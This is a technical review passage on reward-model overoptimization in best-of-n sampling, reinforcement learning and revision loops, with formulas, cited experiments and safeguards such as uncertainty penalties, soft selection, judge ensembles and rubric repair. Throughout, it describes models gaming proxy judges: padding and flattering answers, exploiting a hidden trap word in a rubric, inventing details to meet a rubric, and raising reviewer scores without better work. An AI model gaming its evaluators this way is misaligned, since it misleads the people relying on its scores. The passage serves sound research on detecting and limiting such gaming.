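Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on their gold model's labels. They used these proxies to pick the best of many answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model and, separately, to train that model with reinforcement learning. In both cases, the gold model's score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

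They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. If the original model writes answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the optimized one with probability $\pi(y)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

in units called nats. Keeping only the top-scoring half of a model's answers gives a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Keeping only the top 1% gives 4.6.

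For best-of-n sampling, the divergence has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Picking the best of n makes that answer $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the answers picked gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.8 nats for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, not always the exact value. For example, a model that always writes the same answer has a divergence of zero however many times it tries.

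Gao and colleagues defined the distance $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and fitted these curves to the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each curve has its own values of both. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it later predicted results up to n = 60,000.

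As an invented example, take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Number of answers $n$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | About 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | About 24 million | 0 |

The first six answers bring three quarters of the possible gain. Losing a quarter of that gain after the peak takes about 150 times as many answers as reaching the peak. With these coefficients, a developer choosing among 16 answers would run little risk of overoptimization.

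Larger proxies gave higher peaks and smaller losses, and more training data generally did too. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

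Reinforcement learning increased KL divergence far more than best-of-n did for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at the same proxy score, the gold rewards looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Penalizing KL divergence during training had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Pessimistic selection, as in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), is one attempt to avoid answers unlike the training data.

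The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can vary erratically. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy choosing from ten answers picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a sentence about a tornado (−0.34), and with 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole (0.55). Most people would still prefer the sponge, so the gold model's ranking was also wrong.

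### Whether the same curve appears elsewhere

The rise and fall also occurs in training without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using direct preference optimization and two similar methods. GPT-4 compared the summaries with reference summaries. As the models moved further from their starting point, measured by KL divergence, their win rate rose and then fell. Models that could move far often did best after only a quarter of the training data.

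Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well. The data therefore support the rise and fall in win rates more strongly than they support any exact formula. Win rates still fell when adjusted for length, so the models weren't only exploiting a preference for long summaries.

Noisy preference data can make quality start to fall much sooner. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that with 25% label noise, about the rate at which human annotators disagree, best-of-n got worse when choosing among more than 16 answers. Many revision systems choose among about 16.

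Other curves are possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* credits *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) with identifying four: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but not a clean law for how much. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their model, each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. A developer has $M$ comparisons and can move the language model by at most $K$ nats. The average gain in gold reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

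$$\Delta\leq\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives two separate limits, and the lower one applies.

The first limit comes from the KL budget. The original model chooses answers without any information about their rewards. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity under the new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under the old one. Applying this to $t$ times an answer's reward above the average, for any positive $t$, gives

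$$\Delta\leq\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest when $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and at most about $2pM$ of those suit a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others brings no gain on average. The largest possible gain therefore comes from picking the best of about $2pM$ answers, and the highest of $m$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average answer instead.

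Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this limit by comparing every pair within a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the maximum.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, the data limit is 3.26. Doubling the comparisons raises it by about 6%, to 3.46. A million comparisons raise it only to 4.45, but the useful KL budget grows from 5.3 to 9.9 nats, which corresponds to going from best-of-545 to roughly best-of-54,000. More data therefore raises the limit slowly but allows a much larger search before reaching it.

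To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers each and found the n that gave the highest average gold reward. They then fitted four formulas to the peak gains. These are the results for the smallest proxy with noise-free labels:

| Peak gain grows in line with | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
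|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt M$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than $\log M$. With the smallest proxy, the difference could be due to chance, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two formulas have almost the same shape over this range of $M$, so the experiment is better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact law. The result was similar when noise reversed a third of the labels, and when the researchers reweighted all the answers by their scores instead of picking the best of n.

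The law describes the best gain a developer could achieve. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by checking the gold rewards, which a developer with only a proxy can't do. The formula also levels off once $K$ exceeds the data limit, so it doesn't predict how much quality will fall if the search continues.

If the law holds for human preferences, which Aouad and colleagues haven't tested, a developer who already has many comparisons will gain little from more of the same kind. Which answers people compare may matter more. In the model, comparisons are useful only for the answers they involve. Real reward models generalize further, but perhaps not to heavily revised text. Comparisons that include revisions could therefore be a better use of money, though the experiments didn't test this.

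Gao and colleagues similarly estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ stages, each with fresh human feedback and a new proxy, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold reward. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that distances are additive across stages.

### Whether revision pushes harder than sampling

Researchers seldom measure the KL divergence of a revision loop, partly because it is hard to calculate when many different drafts could lead to the same revised answer. If the writer produces drafts from $\pi$, the editor revises them according to $\mu$, and $\pi'$ is the resulting distribution of final answers, then

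$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\;\leq\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid y_0,x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

The right side is easier to estimate, but it can be far higher than the true divergence. If an editor copied every draft exactly, the distribution of answers wouldn't change, so the true divergence would be zero. The bound would still equal the entropy of the writer's answers, which could exceed 100 nats for a page of text.

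A simpler way to estimate the amount of optimisation is to count candidates. Standard Test-Time Preference Optimization considers 15 answers. If they were independent samples, choosing the best would shift the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats. By this measure, the search applies little optimisation, and with the invented coefficients above, it would stop well before the peak.

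Another reason to treat revision as mild optimisation is that an editor usually keeps most of the draft, so the new version should stay close to the kind of text the judge was trained to score. Most revision loops also run for only a few rounds, whereas reinforcement learning may update a model hundreds of times.

The opposing argument is that a small edit can apply a lot of optimisation pressure if it targets what the judge rewards. Random sampling finds high-scoring answers only by chance, while an editor can use a critique to decide what to add. Suppose scores for ordinary answers are normally distributed, and the judge overrates compliments, summaries and confident wording. If an editor raises the score by 0.75 standard deviations per round by adding these features, it gains 3 standard deviations in four rounds. Best-of-n sampling would need more than 400 answers for the same gain.

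Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because a very small but well-targeted change to a model can alter its behavior substantially. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case reported by Wahi in 2026, in which one prompt change raised a measure called rationale alignment from 23.1% to 80.0%. The change worked by mimicking wording and didn't make the model more precise at identifying defects.

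Experiments support the second argument when the editor sees the judge's feedback. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, AI reviewers gave papers much higher scores after at most eight rounds of revision, although the papers' experiments hadn't changed. GPT-4 also preferred 15 guided answers to the best of 60 independent ones, which suggests that counting candidates understates how much a loop searches.

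Stronger optimisation isn't always worse. With best-of-n sampling, the judge's accuracy determines how much of the gain in score reflects better quality. With revision, this also depends on the changes suggested in the critique. Adding a missing warning about hot water can raise quality as much as the score, while making the tone warmer may raise only the score. A revised answer can therefore be better or worse than a sampled one with the same score.

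Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when compared by proxy score than by KL divergence, so developers could measure revision by proxy score too. They could divide the gain in score by the standard deviation of ordinary answers' scores, then work out how many samples best-of-n would need to produce the same gain. A loop that raises the score by 3 standard deviations would count as roughly best-of-440, even if it generated only five versions. This is only a rough guide, because the gold rewards for best-of-n and reinforcement learning differed somewhat even at equal proxy scores.

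### Quality measured round by round

Gao and colleagues plotted held-out quality against a wide range of optimisation pressure for best-of-n, but no experiment seems to have done the same for revision. Some experiments plot quality against the number of revision rounds, such as the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which humans rated essays over five rewrites guided by a judge.

*Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested ten rounds of revision. Claude Sonnet 4 first wrote advice for rice farmers from a chart of the factors that affected yields on a Japanese farm. In each round, it requested further analyses, wrote code to run them, and rewrote its advice using the results. Twelve crop scientists and 14 LLM judges then rated all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, in random order and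 without knowing which round each came from.

| Raters | First version | Highest average | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| LLM judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The early gain came largely from specific instructions. The first version recommended shallow flooding during hot periods. By round 3, the advice included water depths in centimeters and instructions to protect the plants if maximum temperatures stayed below 22 °C for more than five days. Later versions grew long and complicated. The crop scientists' rating for conciseness fell from 4.83 in round 3 to 2.33 in round 10, by which time the model had produced 93 figures. Their rating for attention to costs rose in the later rounds, although the model had no economic data.

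No judge guided these rewrites, so the decline wasn't caused by overoptimizing a judge's score. Each prompt asked for more analysis, and the advice had to include it. Repeated rewriting can therefore make an answer worse than the original even without optimizing for a score. If quality falls in a loop that does use a judge, the judge may not be the only cause.

The LLM judges' favourite version was within one round of the crop scientists' favourite, so the judges could have helped decide when to stop. Comparing only the first and last versions would have been misleading, because the LLM judges rated the last one higher than the first, while the crop scientists rated it much lower. The experiment covers a single series of rewrites about one farm, so it can't show when quality usually peaks.

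Results on automatic measures are mixed. In *GIER* (2025), a model revised its answers five times. On a scientific claim-checking task, its recall of the supporting evidence changed by +8.3%, +5.4%, +1.7%, +0.1% and −0.9% in successive rounds. On questions about privacy policies, it found more of the relevant sentences each time but also included more irrelevant ones. *CC-GSEO-Bench* (2025) tested optimizing text for AI search engines over ten rounds. All the measures improved for about five rounds, then leveled off or declined.

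*TableSeek* (2026) tests how well models find evidence in large collections of tables. The benefit of additional rounds depended on the model. Qwen3-30B improved through most of seven rounds, and its score nearly doubled from 0.201 to 0.392. GLM-Z1 made most of its gain in the first round, then rose only from 0.206 to 0.225 by the eighth. Stopping after two or three rounds would have made little difference to GLM-Z1 but lost much of Qwen3-30B's improvement.

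## Whether safeguards can keep the score and the quality together

To keep heavy optimization from making answers worse, a developer can limit the judge's influence or check each new version before accepting it. Supporters of revision expect these measures to work because they see reward hacking as an engineering fault that sound procedure can correct. Sceptics reply that every safeguard relies on another imperfect measure. A detector of suspicious answers can flag good ones, and a second judge can overrate the same things as the first.

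*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), generalizes the sceptics' argument. A reward compresses many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. Optimization then favors whichever is easier to produce. The survey concludes that patches for particular tricks are not enough, but it does recommend other safeguards: more detailed rewards, limits on optimization, and judges that developers keep updating.

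Much depends on whether the safeguard makes the same mistakes as the judge. If both overrate confident wording, adding the safeguard changes little.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of answers unlike those the reward model usually sees. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features for ordinary answers. It does this badly for unusual answers, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. The system then selects by an adjusted score:

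$$r_{\text{caution}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the reward model's features, $P$ is the predictor's guess, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength. In the wine stain example, the padded answer scored 1.6 and the clear one 1.4. If their squared errors were 0.5 and 0.1 and $\lambda$ were 1, the adjusted scores would be 1.1 and 1.3, so the clear answer would score higher. But chatbots often compliment questions, so the padded answer might not look unfamiliar.

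In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B wrote up to 512 answers to each problem. The predictor was trained only on that model's answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table shows how often the selected answer was correct at the best number of answers and at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
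| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

These gains are measured against correct answers, so they can't come from another judge's mistakes. On GSM8K, the combination removed most of the decline and reached the highest accuracy. On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer without the reward model worked better.

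In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer had also ignored the required format, so the drop may have been due more to the format than to the faulty reasoning.

A predictor trained on first drafts may treat any heavily edited answer as unfamiliar, even a much better one, which could be a problem for revision. Training it on good revisions might help, but the experiments covered only independently sampled answers.

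### Choosing less greedily

Another approach is to keep the scores but rely less on the highest one. Soft best-of-n, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* examines, selects answer $i$ from $n$ candidates with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

With $\lambda=1$, answers scoring 1, 2 and 3 are chosen with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. At $\lambda=0$ every answer is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

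The difficulty is choosing $\lambda$. The paper proves that, for a broad class of selection methods, average true quality has at most one turning point as optimization increases. For soft selection, in simplified form, the slope is

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[q]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q,r)$$

where $q$ is true quality and $r$ is the proxy score. When quality rises and then falls, the best $\lambda$ is the point where higher scores stop going with higher quality among the answers the rule tends to select. An algorithm called HedgeTune finds this point from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

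In a simulation with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the proxy score matched true quality except in its top 5%, where higher scores meant lower quality. Tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n when there were about 50 or more candidates.

In a more realistic test, the gold standard was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, and the proxies were smaller reward models trained on its labels. Tuned selection reached the peak gold reward and avoided the later fall in that reward. When a proxy's scores consistently disagreed with AlpacaRM's, the best setting was $\lambda=0$, which ignores the proxy.

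HedgeTune needs true scores, but only for a one-time calibration. The paper suggests using a stronger LLM judge or a more expensive reward model when human ratings aren't available. The calibration then inherits that judge's faults, which can be serious, as when the gold judge approved made-up refusals.

### Combining several judges

Ensembles, which combine several reward models' scores, are an older safeguard. In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues published *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The same year, *Helping or Herding?* made a more guarded claim in its subtitle, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

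A formula from Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, shows why adding judges eventually stops helping. Suppose $m$ judges are choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Each judge's evidence for the right answer is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two judges is $\eta$. The average of their evidence still has mean 1, but its variance is $\sigma^2(1+\eta(m-1))/m$. The ensemble therefore chooses correctly with probability

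$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If each judge is right 75% of the time, five independent judges are right 93% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reach only 81%, and no number of judges can exceed 83%.

Judges often share mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, more than half of the trained model's wrong answers still passed when judges from three developers all had to accept them. One judge with different weaknesses would therefore help a developer more than several similar ones.

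Wang and colleagues also propose fitting a weight for each judge on a small set of answers with known true rewards. Weights can be negative, so a judge that is usually wrong can still contribute. They report that this made selection more robust on visual questions and mathematics, where answers can be checked.

### Where hedged selection falls short

Some systems use one model to filter out unsafe answers and another to choose the best remaining answer. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) finds that this second step can favor answers that the filter wrongly let through.

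In one simulation, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe but passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as large on the unsafe answers. Of the answers the system returned, 2.3% were unsafe with one candidate and 99.96% with 8,192 candidates.

The effect was smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard, and used a separate classifier, HarmBench, to check whether the selected answers were unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% for one candidate to 13.4% for 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%.

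They also tested hedged selection, which limits how strongly the system can favor high-scoring answers. If $\kappa$ is the unsafe share among answers that pass the filter, and $C$ measures how far selection departs from random choice ($C=1$), then

$$\left|P(\text{unsafe})-\kappa\right|\leq\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

This limit holds for any number of candidates, but it can be loose. With $\kappa$ at 2.5% and $C$ at 2, it still allows an unsafe share of 18%.

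When Beaver ranked the answers, hedging kept the unsafe share closer to that of random choice. With Skywork, hedged selection returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection. Skywork tended to rank safe answers higher, and hedging reduced that benefit. A developer therefore needs to know something about the reward model's errors before deciding whether to hedge.

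The theory covers independent samples, not revision. Wachi and colleagues warn that repeatedly steering answers towards high scores might amplify the filter's mistakes more, though they didn't test this.

In robot experiments, researchers can control the judge's errors exactly. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a model propose 75 possible actions at each step of a simulated task. A verifier predicted the results of each action using a second simulation with deliberate errors. The table compares taking the top-scoring action with soft selection. Benchmark rules determined whether the robot completed the task safely.

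| Error in the verifier | Safe completion: top score → soft | Safety violations: top score → soft |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely and violated a safety rule in 10.3%, so soft selection helped only modestly. Each row also uses a different value for how sharply selection favors high scores, and no single value worked best in every case. Each percentage is based on 600 attempts, so some of the four-point gains could be due to chance.

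Khattar and colleagues also fitted new weights for the safety and progress scores, following the method in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. For the arm that responded too weakly, they fitted the weights on three tasks and tested them on the other 57. Safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. Calibrating on a few tasks may therefore worsen results on others.

### Accepting or rejecting each revision

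A revision system can also reject any revision that its judge rates below the draft. In a hypothetical example, an editor revises 100 answers, making 60 better and 40 worse. A judge that is right 75% of the time in both groups accepts 45 of the better revisions and 10 of the worse ones. The system keeps the draft for the other 45 answers.

Now suppose the judge's errors favor the editor's style, so the judge accepts 95% of the better revisions and 65% of the worse ones. The table also covers the case where the drafts are stronger and only 40 of the 100 revisions are improvements.

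| Rule | 60 better, 40 worse: accepted | Net gain | 40 better, 60 worse: accepted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every revision | 60 better, 40 worse | +20 | 40 better, 60 worse | −20 |
| Unbiased judge | 45 better, 10 worse | +35 | 30 better, 15 worse | +15 |
| Judge that favors the editor's style | 57 better, 26 worse | +31 | 38 better, 39 worse | −1 |

With weak drafts, the biased judge produces almost the same net gain as the unbiased one, but it accepts more than twice as many harmful revisions. With strong drafts, the benefit disappears. The judge's verdicts would not reveal this, because they would show 77 improvements.

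The order of the answers can sway LLM judges, so a strict rule accepts a revision only if it wins in both orders. If the unbiased judge's errors in the two orders were independent, this rule would accept only two or three of the 40 worse revisions, but also only about 34 of the 60 better ones. A judge that overrates the editor's style will do so in either order, so the rule offers little protection against that bias.

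*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder version. The same model writes feedback, revises the answer and compares the revision with the previous answer. If it prefers the revision, the loop continues from there. Otherwise, the loop stops and keeps the previous answer. The order in which the model sees the two answers alternates, but the revision doesn't have to win in both orders. The loop runs for at most ten rounds.

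GPT-4 compared this loop's answers with those from a loop that revised without a judge. It had no clear preference after one or two rounds, but with more rounds it preferred the judged loop's answers up to 72.5% of the time. When Cayir and colleagues scored acronyms for accuracy, the judged loop got 81.2% right, compared with 74.8% for single answers. The loop also shortened deliberately wordy drafts by 52%, so revision under a judge doesn't always make answers longer.

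The judge became less reliable as the loop went on. When Cayir and colleagues repeated its comparisons in random order, it always chose the first revision over the draft again. Its agreement with its earlier choices fell to 80% within four revisions, and to about 50% when it compared the final answer with the rejected revision. That last choice was effectively random, so chance largely determined when the loop stopped.

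Cayir and colleagues then trained two Llama models on the revised answers and had four LLM judges compare them with models trained on the original data. The 8-billion-parameter model won 61.6% of comparisons according to GPT-4, 62.1% according to Claude, 64.2% according to Gemini and 69.3% according to Llama-3.3-70B. That last judge is also the model Cayir and colleagues name as their example of a combined editor and judge. The agreement among the four judges suggests a real gain by their standards, but no people rated the answers.

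### Smaller edits and fewer rounds

Another safeguard is to limit the size of edits. When Ziegenbein and colleagues rewarded more careful edits, fewer of the arguments passed their classifier, and small changes still added up over repeated rounds. A useful limit would therefore cap the distance from the original draft, not just from the previous version.

Small edits can still mislead a judge, as the word "complementary" did in the AI paper reviews. A limit on edit size can also block good revisions, since a draft that misunderstands the question may need a complete rewrite.

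Stopping after one or two rounds has better support. Human raters saw little improvement in the college essays after the first rewrite, and most of the counseling gains found by the clinical judge came within two rounds, though the crop scientists preferred the third revision of the farming advice. A fixed limit is most useful when the only feedback is a judge's opinion, because the editor can't avoid the limit by flattering the judge. When each round brings a new measurement, as with GPT-5.5's code, stopping early could miss more improvement.

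### Repairing a faulty rubric

Sometimes the fault lies in the written instructions that define a good answer. Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, has the model repair these instructions in four steps:

1. The model writes an answer using the original rubric.
2. It critiques that answer using the same rubric.
3. It rewrites the rubric, with the answer and critique in view.
4. It writes a new answer using the revised rubric.

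Gallego hid a trap in rubrics for creative writing. It was text that looked like internal scoring code, according to which any answer containing an arbitrary word, such as "exorbitant", would get the highest score. Across five models, with 48 tasks each, an average of 59% of first answers contained the trap word. Repairing the rubric reduced this to 3.2%, while a simple warning not to exploit the rubric reduced it only to about 42% on average.

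Counting a trap word requires no judgment, so the reduction is reliable. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the answers against the original rubric without the trap, quality rose for four models and stayed the same for the fifth. In a coding test with two agents and eight tasks each, the repair reduced exploitation of a similar trap from 63% for one agent and 75% for the other to zero for both.

The trap may have been unusually easy to remove. In one example, its text said that the code was internal and the model should not release it. The prompt in step 3 asked for a version of the rubric to use with other models, so a model could have left the trap out just to keep it private. The comparison also doesn't show whether asking for a clean rubric would have been enough without the first answer and critique.

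Ordinary faults in a rubric are harder to find. A rubric that asks for personal detail seems reasonable, and the fault shows only when an editor invents a friend named Lisa to satisfy it. A reward model has no written rubric to rewrite.

### How to test a revision system

A sound test includes scores from a held-out judge, preferably one from a different developer than the proxy judge. Khattar and colleagues, for example, scored each selected action with both a flawed verifier and an accurate simulator. In a task that involved placing a frying pan, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the verifier's score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the simulator's score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. A developer can do the same with revised answers by plotting both judges' scores after each round.

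Machine judges share faults, so human judgments should be the main measure of quality for open-ended writing. Raters should compare each draft with its revision in random order, without knowing which is which, and be able to declare a tie. For factual answers, they also need time and sources to check claims. Comparing the revision with the best of several unedited drafts, produced with the same amount of computation, would show whether editing works better than just picking the best draft.

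Length needs a separate check. The editor could also produce a version at the draft's original length. If readers prefer only the longer version, the added text accounts for the preference, and readers can then say whether it was useful. This would be a better test than looking only at pairs in which the revision is within, say, 10% of the draft's length, because the editor may have changed little in those answers, so they might not be typical.

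The report should give wins, losses and ties, not just an average. Suppose readers judge 200 revisions and find 90 better, 80 about the same and 30 worse. The net win rate is +30%, but 15% of the answers got worse, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 21%. Random mistakes by readers will turn some ties and wins into losses, so several people should judge each pair. Even if a test found no losses in 100 answers, the true loss rate could still be about 3%.

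Developers also need to test a system on prompts they didn't use to choose its settings, such as the number of rounds, the strength of a penalty or the weights of several judges. They should also replace the tests regularly. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that a fixed collection of known tricks can become another target, so a system may learn to avoid those tricks while using new ones that the test doesn't cover.
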